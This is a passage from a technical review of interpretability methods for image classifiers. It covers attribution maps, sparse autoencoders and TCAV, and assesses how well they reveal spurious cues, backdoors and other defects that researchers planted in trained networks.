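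It is hard to learn about a classifier's errors from these pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues note that activation maximisation describes a network as a whole, not its prediction for a particular input image. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, add that synthesised pictures can be unrealistic or misleading, and that the method has no built-in way to test whether what the pictures show affects the model's answers. If the picture for "cow" contains something like grass, grass probably raises the "cow" logit, but the picture doesn't show whether the classifier gets any real cow wrong because grass is missing.

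### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated patterns, so reading a network one unit at a time does not work well. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a few active features out of many. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe the basic version with three equations:

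Encoder: z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

Decoder: x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z(i)|

Here x is a list of activations from the classifier, z is a longer list of feature values, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from z. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are adjustable parameters. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values.

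The features come without names, so people interpret each one by looking at the patches of real images that activate it most. Stevens and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions. They found one feature that responds to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoon collisions.

Olson and colleagues tested more systematically whether features correspond to meaningful groups. They trained autoencoders on all 40 layers of DINOv2, another vision model, and compared each feature with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges the ImageNet categories under broader headings such as whales or woodwind instruments. They found the narrowest heading that covered all the categories a feature responded to, and 479 of the 491,520 features responded to nearly every category under that heading. Only six of an equal number of random directions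 did so, and none of DINOv2's own 61,440 units did. Features therefore match meaningful groups far more often than chance, but only about 0.1% of them match this closely. A feature can be useful without matching a WordNet heading, and a feature that responds to a spurious cue probably would not match one.

### What the user must already have

All these methods require access to the network's internals, whereas a held-out test requires only its outputs. The methods differ in what else the user must supply, most importantly whether the user must already have an image or concept that shows the fault.

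| Method | What the user supplies besides the network | What the user needs in order to learn about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | One picture | A picture that the classifier gets wrong, or one that contains the spurious cue |
| TCAV | Pictures of a named concept and of one category | A suspicion about the right concept |
| Influence functions | The training data and one labelled test picture | A picture that the classifier gets wrong |
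| Activation maximisation | The choice of a unit or category | No example, but the ability to recognise the fault in a synthetic picture |
| Caricature | One picture and the choice of a layer | A picture that brings out the fault |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled pictures | No example, but the ability to spot the faulty feature among thousands |

Someone who has a labelled picture that the classifier gets wrong already knows about that error. An attribution map or a list of influential training pictures might explain it and point to other errors of the same kind. But the explanation can fail when the cause is something missing from the picture. Bacha and George show this with a classifier of sheep and cows, trained after they had pasted a red square onto the training pictures of sheep. The classifier mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted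 the animal. A map of the test picture cannot mark a missing square, so the cause was visible only in the training pictures.

TCAV can reveal a failure without an example of it, but only if the user thinks to test for the concept involved. To learn that a skin cancer classifier relies on rulers, for example, a user would have to think of collecting pictures with rulers in them.

Activation maximisation and sparse autoencoders are the only methods in the table that could reveal a fault nobody had in mind, but they require a lot of inspection. An autoencoder with 8,192 features and 50 example patches for each gives a user 409,600 patches to look through, and nothing marks which features are harmful. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that finding features worth manipulating still takes manual exploration.

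### Randomising the weights and labels

Attribution maps are hard to check because nobody knows what the right map looks like. If the map for a photo of a cow highlights the grass, either the classifier relies on grass or the method is wrong. Researchers therefore test for properties that any faithful map should have.

One such property is that the map depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known test of this. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the resulting maps with the original. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even after all the weights had been replaced.

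Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its map of a small bird still showed the bird's outline after several layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which carry the outline into the map whatever the network does. But the pattern of positive and negative scores lost nearly all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person who looks only at which areas are bright could easily miss this change.

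In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, yet its guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero marked most of the digit, as one might expect from a working classifier. The researchers also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Its output looked strikingly similar to the guided backpropagation maps. A map can therefore look convincing without containing much information about the classifier.

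The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. It catches problems that other measures miss. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) observes that some methods fail it despite excellent results elsewhere. But researchers disagree about what a failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that other influences on the map have to be ruled out before interpreting a failure, and constructs tasks on which guided backpropagation does as well as the plain gradient.

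Denain and Steinhardt's results also suggest that guided backpropagation does more than detect edges. It detected the images containing a backdoor trigger with an AUROC of 1.00 for all six of their backdoored networks. They scored each map by how much it differed from normal networks' maps of the same image, and an edge detector would have produced no difference.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

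A faithful map also gives its highest scores to pixels that matter to the prediction. In a deletion test, a program blanks out or scrambles the highest-scored pixels and measures how far the category's score falls. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the highest-scored pixels first. The map does well if the category's score falls faster during deletion, or rises faster during insertion, than it would with randomly chosen pixels.

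Sundararajan and colleagues object that a picture with scrambled pixels resembles nothing in the network's training data, so the network's score may fall for that reason alone. Insertion tests can favor pixels that are enough for the network but give a person no idea what it is using. The scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues selected on CIFAR-10 would score extremely well in such a test, although people shown only those pixels could rarely name the object.

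Retraining is meant to address the objection about unnatural pictures. Researchers delete the highest-scored pixels from all the training and test pictures, train a new network on what is left, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new network has been trained on pictures with gaps, but it may rely on different evidence from the original. If grass and the outline of a cow are each enough to identify a cow, a network trained without the grass will still recognise cows, even if the original network relied entirely on grass. A map that correctly marked the grass would then fail the test. The shape of the gaps can also reveal the correct label, much as the positions of the surviving pixels could in the experiment by Carter and colleagues.

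Retraining suits influence functions better, because their scores are predictions about retraining. For a misclassified handwritten digit, Koh and Liang took the 500 training pictures with the largest estimated influence on it. They retrained a simple linear classifier without each picture in turn, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. Bacha and George tested their maps of training pictures on a small convolutional network, with a check that required less computation. They kept only the top 10% of a training picture's pixels and trained the network on it for one more step. This lowered the loss on the related test picture by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%.

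Another common test is whether the map falls on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the region that Grad-CAM highlighted and compared it with boxes drawn by people. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM's boxes were wrong for 56.5% of pictures, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps. This test can mislead anyone looking for spurious cues, because it penalises a map that correctly shows a classifier relying on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar point about a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where integrated gradients also marked the leaf.

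### Blurring aircraft parts and suppressing features

Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct test, called ablation, in which a program switches off one feature and passes the altered activity through the rest of the network. Stevens and colleagues first add back any of the original activity that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that only the feature differs. In a hand-picked example, they turned down a feature for blue feathers and, as one would hope, the predicted class for a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

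In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a network to distinguish 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last feature layer. This layer divides each picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Sharma picked eight features that were easy to name, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and took the 50 test patches that activated each feature most.

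For each patch, Sharma blurred that part of the picture and, separately, suppressed the feature inside the network. The table gives the average effect of each. The averages for suppression exclude any distortion from the autoencoder itself.

| Change | Fall in the correct category's logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the selected patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
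| Blur the selected patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature in the selected patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature in all 49 patches | 0.098 | 0% |

Removing the feature from the whole picture had about 2% of the effect of blurring the area where it was strongest. Sharma attributes this to the network's evidence being spread over many features and places, so that removing any one of them has little effect. This is plausible and could be tested by suppressing groups of related features. But blurring also removes everything else in the area, including whatever the other 8,191 features respond to. The comparison with random patches is also lenient. Some of those patches probably show sky or runway, so a feature that responded to any part of an aircraft might have passed.

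Blurring would thus confirm a user's suspicion that the network relies on landing gear, while suppression would almost refute it. The study supports the weaker claim that these features mark places in the image that matter. It covers only eight hand-picked features in one network, and it measured their effect on the correct category's score without looking for errors.

### Textual explanations of known errors

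Explanations in words would spare users from having to interpret a map or name a feature. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) present one such method, FaithTrace, in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. Unusually, they test it on real misclassified images.

For each prediction, a language model writes 100 descriptions that fit the predicted category, and a model that also takes the picture as input writes 30 more. The classifier has never processed text, so FaithTrace connects it to these phrases through CLIP, which represents pictures and phrases as lists of numbers that can be compared. A simple formula, fitted on ImageNet pictures, translates the classifier's features into CLIP's numbers. For each phrase, the program finds the change in the classifier's features that would bring the picture closest to the phrase, and calculates how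 much a small step in that direction would raise the predicted category's logit. TCAV uses the same calculation, but with concept pictures instead of a phrase. The phrases with the largest effect become the explanation.

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the top three phrases from FaithTrace with those from other methods on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. For a ResNet-50, fewer than 1% of FaithTrace's phrases pointed in a direction that lowered the logit, compared with 18% for the researchers' earlier method and 71% for phrases drawn at random from the same list.

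FaithTrace was almost certain to do best in this comparison, because it selects the phrases with the largest effect on the logit and success is measured by that same effect. A second measure takes larger steps in the same direction and records how much the predicted category's lead over the next-highest category grows. This adds little independent evidence when a classifier's last step is a weighted sum, as in a ResNet, because the logit then rises in exact proportion to the step. The 71% for random phrases is odd, because the language models wrote all of them to fit the predicted category. Perhaps most of the phrases are irrelevant to the classifier, or the translation through CLIP is unreliable.

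Such an explanation might help researchers work out why a classifier made a mistake. In one example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and FaithTrace's top phrase was "wetland habitat". The other methods produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which would fit many pictures of birds. Most of the training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, so it is reasonable to suggest that the habitat may have led to the error. Someone would still have to check this on other pictures of jays in wetlands. The researchers also started with a picture they already knew the classifier had got wrong.

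### From a faithful explanation to an unknown failure

To pass these tests, an explanation has to depend on the network and mark things that affect its output, but it does not have to distinguish good evidence from bad. A complete printout of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could find a failure by reading it.

A readable explanation can also leave the user to do most of the work of finding failures. Take a classifier that relies partly on grass to recognise cows, and a test set in which every cow stands on grass. A faithful map highlights both the animal and the grass. It changes when the weights are randomised, and deleting the highlighted pixels lowers the score, so it passes the tests. To use this map to find a failure on beaches, the user has to notice the grass, realise that cows also stand elsewhere, and find pictures of cows on beaches. Even then, the user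 may find no failure, because a classifier can use grass as additional evidence and still recognise every cow on a beach. None of the tests measures how many such possibilities a user would have to check to find one real failure.

In other cases, investigators have no clue about where to look. Denain and Steinhardt trained three networks without any pictures of one category, such as backpacks, so the networks got every picture of that category wrong. None of the five transparency methods they tried could tell these networks from normal ones on 50 random test images, which probably included few if any pictures of the missing category. An ordinary accuracy count on the 50 backpack pictures in ImageNet's validation set would have been zero for a network trained without backpacks.

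## Experiments with defects planted in the model

In 2022, two groups planted defects in image classifiers to test whether transparency methods reveal faults the user has no reason to suspect. Adebayo and colleagues planted spurious cues in X-rays and photographs of dogs, and Denain and Steinhardt trained networks in seven abnormal ways. Both groups concluded that the methods mostly failed, though some of their measurements support this less well than others.

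### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling apart ten breeds of dog. They trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50. They planted the hospital tag, the stripes or the blurred background in the training pictures of one category, and measured a network's reliance on the cue by its spurious score:

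spurious score = P( f(x + cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the predicted category for a picture x without the cue, and j is the category that had the cue in training. If adding the tag moves 90 out of 100 X-rays from other age groups into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. A network counted as defective if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1.

The researchers then compared attribution maps from defective and normal networks, using three measures of similarity:

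- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) compares the defective network's map of a picture containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value means that the map points to the cue.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the two networks' maps of a picture without the cue. A high value means that a user who has no picture with the cue would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the two networks' maps of a picture with the cue. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal network's map with the ideal one. A high value means that the map marks the cue even though the network ignores it.

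Similarity here is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their average SSIM values for the hospital tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of a picture.

| Task | Method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
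| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
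| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The defective networks' maps mark the tag, but so do the normal networks' maps, since the FAM-GT scores are almost as high as the K-SSD scores. A user needs a clear gap between the two. Integrated gradients shows a gap on hand X-rays (0.67 against 0.46) but hardly any on dogs (0.79 against 0.77). With the plain gradient, the normal network's maps of dogs match the tag slightly better than the defective network's do. A user would therefore learn very little about the network from seeing the tag highlighted in a map of a dog photograph. One likely reason is that a tag has sharp edges, which some of these methods mark regardless of what the network has learned.

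The blurred background was harder to find even when the researchers looked for it. K-SSD was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks. These low scores may be partly due to the ideal map, which marks the whole background. A network could recognise the blur from the border between the sharp and blurred areas, and a faithful map would then mark only the border.

Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test the cues alongside ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, which a radiologist had marked. Testing the cues revealed the defective networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur, and gave no false alarms for normal networks. The scores for the ordinary concepts alone did not differ significantly between normal and defective networks. This does not establish that the scores are the same, but it is unsurprising because TCAV tests only the concepts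 a user names.

Proposing concepts automatically might remove this limitation. One such method cuts pictures into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions have a similar limitation. Given a test picture with the tag, they ranked more tagged training pictures near the top for a defective network than for a normal one. To find the defect, a user would have to choose a tagged picture and notice what the top-ranked examples had in common. A common quality check would be misleading here. It measures the share of top-ranked training pictures that belong to the test picture's own category, and this share rose when the network relied on a cue.

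### What the similarity scores leave out

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM scores that attribution maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But except for guided backpropagation, the scores are only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on their own scale. Read literally, the defective network's maps look quite different from a normal network's even without a tag in the picture, which would be a reason for concern and contradict their conclusion.

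Neither reading is safe without knowing how much the maps from two normal networks differ, because equally sound networks can produce different maps if they start from different random weights. A score of 0.37 between a normal and a defective network is unremarkable if two normal networks typically score 0.37 with each other, but it is a strong warning if they typically score 0.80. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, which would have been enough to compare normal networks with each other, but they did not report that comparison.

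The high CCM scores of guided backpropagation are easier to interpret. Its maps hardly change when all the weights are random, so a planted tag is unlikely to change them much. The researchers also note that FAM is usually higher than CCM, and infer that the maps are more prone to false alarms than to revealing a defect. But the pictures used for FAM contain an extra object with sharp edges, and if both networks' maps mark it, that alone will make the maps more similar. FAM-GT is better evidence of false alarms because it measures directly whether a normal network's map marks the tag.

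### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Similarity scores are also a poor substitute for a person's judgement, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess a classifier of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with the field. Participants saw the classifier's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or no explanation. The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

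| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, defective model | Informed, normal model | Informed, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores gave the defective model a median rating below the midpoint. This fits the other results, since TCAV gives a separate score for the tag on request and seldom raises a false alarm. An informed user of SmoothGrad still has to decide whether a bright tag on a map is meaningful.

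The uninformed participants' ratings are less clearly negative than Adebayo and colleagues' summary that none of the methods was effective for them. Without an explanation, these participants rated both models 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the normal model 4 and the defective one 3, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. The researchers count only a clear rejection as success, which is reasonable if the question is whether a hospital would stop a bad model. But a one-point difference on this scale is weak evidence, since informed participants without an explanation rated the defective model higher than the normal one, probably by chance.

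The ratings also measure only whether people distrust a model. Someone can give a low rating without identifying the cue or any image the classifier gets wrong.

### Measuring abnormality against normal variation

Denain and Steinhardt built the missing comparison into their measure. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, identical except for their random starting points. To test a suspect network, they produced an explanation of the same picture for each of the 13 networks and calculated an anomaly score:

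A = (average of d(z, z(i)) over all 12 normal networks) / (average of d(z(i), z(j)) over all pairs of normal networks)

Here z is the suspect network's explanation, z(i) is the i-th normal network's explanation, and d is the distance between two explanations. If the normal networks' explanations are 0.2 apart on average and the suspect's explanation is 0.3 away from them, the score is 1.5. A score near 1 means the suspect differs from the normal networks about as much as they differ from each other.

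The explanations are all pictures, so the researchers could use the same distance measure for each. They chose LPIPS, which passes two pictures through another network and compares the resulting internal features. LPIPS matches people's judgements of similarity well, so it roughly approximates how similar two explanations would look to a person.

They averaged the score over 50 random test pictures and counted a suspect as detected if its average was higher than every normal network's. A thirteenth normal network would score higher than the other 12 about once in 13 tries, so the rule should give a false alarm about 8% of the time.

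The 24 abnormal networks fall into two groups. Denain and Steinhardt call a defect stark if it usually lowers accuracy on the ordinary validation images. Three networks trained on noisy pictures reached at most 40% accuracy on the validation images. One trained on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely on shape, reached 60%. Most of the six networks trained adversarially, on pictures changed slightly to cause errors, also lost accuracy.

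The remaining 14 networks have subtle defects, which mainly affect particular kinds of picture. Six have backdoors. Four were trained on sets in which between 10% and 100% of the pictures had the number of the correct category printed in a corner. Three were trained without any pictures from one category, and one was trained on pictures with blurred faces. The table shows how many of these networks each method detected.

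| Defect | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark* | | | | | | |
| Noisy training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| *Subtle* | | | | | | |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Printed category number | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
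| Missing category | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five methods detected the stark defects in 47 of 50 tests (94%) and the subtle ones in 26 of 70 (37%). All three misses on stark defects involved the same network, which had the mildest adversarial training. The methods were therefore most reliable on networks whose defects would already have shown up in an ordinary accuracy figure.

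No method was best at detecting both backdoors and printed numbers. Integrated gradients did worst on backdoors but detected all four networks trained with printed numbers. Caricatures did best on backdoors but detected only one of those four. An auditor who did not know the type of defect therefore could not have picked the right method in advance.

Some of these counts also depend on the distance measure. When Denain and Steinhardt based LPIPS on two other networks, guided backpropagation detected one of the six backdoored networks with the first and five with the second, instead of four. Integrated gradients still detected all four networks trained with printed numbers, which makes that result more convincing.

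Ordinary testing might have caught even some of the subtle defects. Denain and Steinhardt cite an estimate that ImageNet accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points when only the random starting point changes. The backdoors lowered accuracy by up to one point. An auditor with 12 normal networks for comparison could have noticed a drop of that size without looking at any explanation. Leaving out one category in 1,000 is harder to detect this way because it lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

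### Finding the pictures that trigger the defect

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score picks out the pictures on which a network misbehaves. They call this localisation, though it locates whole pictures, not areas within them. For each network, they calculated the score's AUROC on 40 normal pictures and 40 that bring out the defect, such as pictures with a backdoor trigger or from the missing category. With so few pictures, an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 is indistinguishable from guessing. Ranges in the table cover several networks or, for caricatures, several layers.

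| Method | Backdoor | Missing spaniel | Missing gown | Missing backpack | Printed number | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.69–0.80 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94–0.99 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.42–0.85 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.95–0.99 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.96–1.00 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.79 |
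| Caricatures | 0.37–0.93 | 0.38–0.66 | 0.32–0.61 | 0.41–0.67 | 0.39–0.77 | 0.28–0.82 |

All four attribution methods separated the backdoor pictures almost perfectly. They also did fairly well on the network trained with blurred faces, where the researchers used pictures of people with harmonicas. But for academic gowns and backpacks, two of the missing categories, they did little or no better than guessing. Grad-CAM did better on the missing breed of spaniel, with an AUROC of 0.81.

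Backdoors probably differ from missing categories because a trigger gives the network new evidence, which a map can highlight. A network that has never learned the category "backpack" probably assigns the picture to another category on the basis of the same object. Its map then highlights the backpack, as a normal network's map would, even though the network gives the object the wrong name. Many natural errors are probably of this kind, including confusions between similar species.

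Integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85 when up to half of the training pictures had a number printed on them, but 0.42 when all of them did. Denain and Steinhardt were surprised that a stronger cue was harder to find. One possible explanation is that a network trained only on numbered pictures also behaves strangely when the number is absent. Its maps of the normal pictures would then be abnormal too, so they could not be used to tell the two sets apart.

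An auditor could have looked for pictures that the suspect network classified differently from most normal networks. This simpler method might have done as well as the maps on backdoors and better on missing categories, because the backdoored networks misclassified nearly every picture with a trigger, and a network cannot output a category it was not trained on. It requires the same 12 reference networks but no explanations or labels.

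Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, so they argue that failing them is strong evidence against a method, while passing them proves little. The normal networks in the tests are unusually alike, which makes a defective one easier to spot. In practice, an auditor would have to compare networks with different designs and training settings. The argument is convincing for methods used as people would use them, by looking at the pictures, but it does not cover any information the maps may contain that people cannot see.

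### Information in the maps that people miss

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) addressed this question in a direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced the person with a second classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a defective network. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

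For each cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks to rely on it and 100 not to. They trained the detector on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, so it could not succeed by memorising individual networks. In theory, the detector's loss also measures how different the two sets of explanations are, because it equals 1 minus their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that never overlap. But this only holds for a nearly ideal detector, so they report accuracy instead.

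They first checked both scoring systems on artificial explanations. An ideal map marks a planted stripe whenever a defective network would use it, and a useless map is pure noise. The detector reached 82% accuracy with the ideal maps and 51% with noise. K-SSD was 1.00 for the ideal maps and 0.97 for noise, and CCM was 0.99 for the ideal maps and 1.00 for noise. These similarity scores cannot be interpreted on an absolute scale, because they are nearly the same for a perfect explanation and for noise. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity close to zero for two random pictures, so the scores evidently depend a lot on how the maps are prepared, which is another reason to compare them with the variation among normal networks.

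The detector also worked on real explanations. The pictures came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. With maps from integrated gradients, the detector's accuracy was 72% to 83% on dSprites and 99% to 100% on 3dshapes. With influential training examples, it was 80% to 89% on dSprites and 68% to 87% on 3dshapes. With a method that extracts concepts, it was 71% to 74% on dSprites and 57% to 72% on 3dshapes.

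Most surprisingly, the detector was still at least 98% accurate on 3dshapes when given maps of pictures that contained no cue and belonged to a category that never had one. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person. Relying on a cue for one category seems to change how the network processes other categories. This contradicts the idea that explanations are useless without a picture of the cue, at least for very simple images.

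However, the detector learned from 140 networks with known diagnoses, and the defective ones all relied on the same kind of cue as those in the test. An auditor looking for an unknown defect has no such examples. The result shows that explanations contain usable information about that kind of cue, but a detector for unknown cues would have to recognise types it had never encountered. The traces might also be side effects of training on altered pictures, in which case they would identify the training set but not the network's defect. Finding failures would require a further step that turns "this network is abnormal" into a description or a picture of the defect.

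### Shortcut audits of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made this kind of comparison more automatic and applied it to more realistic pictures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that tests whether a network relies on a suspected attribute, such as a person's sex. It requires three networks: the one under audit, one that learns the same task from data balanced by the attribute, and one that learns to predict the attribute itself.

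OSCAR divides each attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes the median rank of each region over all test pictures. This produces one list of ranks per network. It then calculates a partial correlation:

ρ = correlation between e(audited) and e(attribute)

Here e(audited) is what remains of the audited network's ranks after subtracting a straight-line fit to the balanced network's ranks, and e(attribute) is the same for the attribute network. A high ρ means the audited network uses the same parts of the image as the attribute network, beyond what the task requires. Like the anomaly score, ρ compares a network with a reference, but it needs only one reference network.

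The attributes in these experiments are natural, but the researchers made the links between attributes and labels much stronger. Achara and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from other colours in photographs of celebrities, using 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. They did the same with sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and made a similar selection for sex and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 and fell as the training data became more balanced.

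In a further check, a simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the internal features of the biased hair-colour network with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC was 0.97 for the balanced network, which treated the groups much more equally. A network can therefore represent an attribute without relying on it much, which is a reason to be cautious about any method that only shows that a feature is present.

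OSCAR requires the auditor to name an attribute and label pictures for it, so it cannot find unknown cues. The auditor can also use those labels to calculate each group's accuracy directly. The biased ResNet-50 was only 21% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour, so the failure was obvious without a map. OSCAR also indicates where the cue is. Reducing the weight of the regions it identified, and raising that of regions relevant to the task, increased the worst group's accuracy to 75%. Shifting the same weights to the wrong places had almost no effect on average. On the chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and a second type of network did slightly worse than before.

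A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide cues that affect only some pictures. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the correlation separately for each picture and group the resulting maps by pattern. They used faces, chest X-rays, skin lesions, tissue samples and birds. Sex, hospital and image source are natural attributes, but the researchers made the bird pictures by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. They again deliberately created the strong links with the labels in all five datasets.

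This method does help find individual errors. The researchers used the known errors in half of the test pictures to estimate each group's risk of error, then ranked the other half by risk. The 20% of pictures with the highest risk contained far more than 20% of the errors. In one group of faces, the network got nine of the ten most typical pictures wrong, and most of the ten showed blond men. The researchers had made blond men scarce in the training data, so anyone who knew about the planted link would have looked at blond men first.

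It is less certain that the maps show what caused the errors. If a network relies on the regions marked as a shortcut, covering them should reduce the gap in accuracy between its best and worst groups. For a ResNet-50 on the birds, the gap instead grew by 2 to 7 points, depending on the version of the maps. On the chest X-rays, it shrank by 6 to 12 points, but covering random regions also shrank it, by 2 to 6 points on average. Covering the regions marked as relevant to the task had a much clearer effect, usually a large loss of accuracy. Achara and colleagues caution that covering parts of a picture creates an unnatural image, and that both networks may ignore a marked region.

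Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is closer to a search for unknown cues, because the user does not have to name one. It makes an attribution map for every picture and clusters the maps by similarity. A person then inspects the clusters. For instance, if half of the handwritten zeros in a training set are red, one cluster contains zeros that the network recognises by colour and another contains those it recognises by shape.

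Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy under difficult but realistic conditions, with little data and few pictures that break the link between cue and label. They too planted their cues. In one dataset of faces, they put a watermark on every picture and usually made it bolder on pictures of smiling people. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups, which is a serious weakness because the network is most likely to fail on the rare pictures without the usual cue.

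The study is mainly about repairing networks. Methods that use explanations generally did better than methods that do not, and the most consistent was one that Bender had helped to develop. But most of the repair methods require information about which pictures contain the cue, so they depend on an earlier diagnosis. Delzer and Bender also found that the validation data contained too few of the rare pictures to choose reliably between repaired networks, so the shortage of such pictures in held-out data limits the use of explanations as well as ordinary testing.

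### From planted to natural defects

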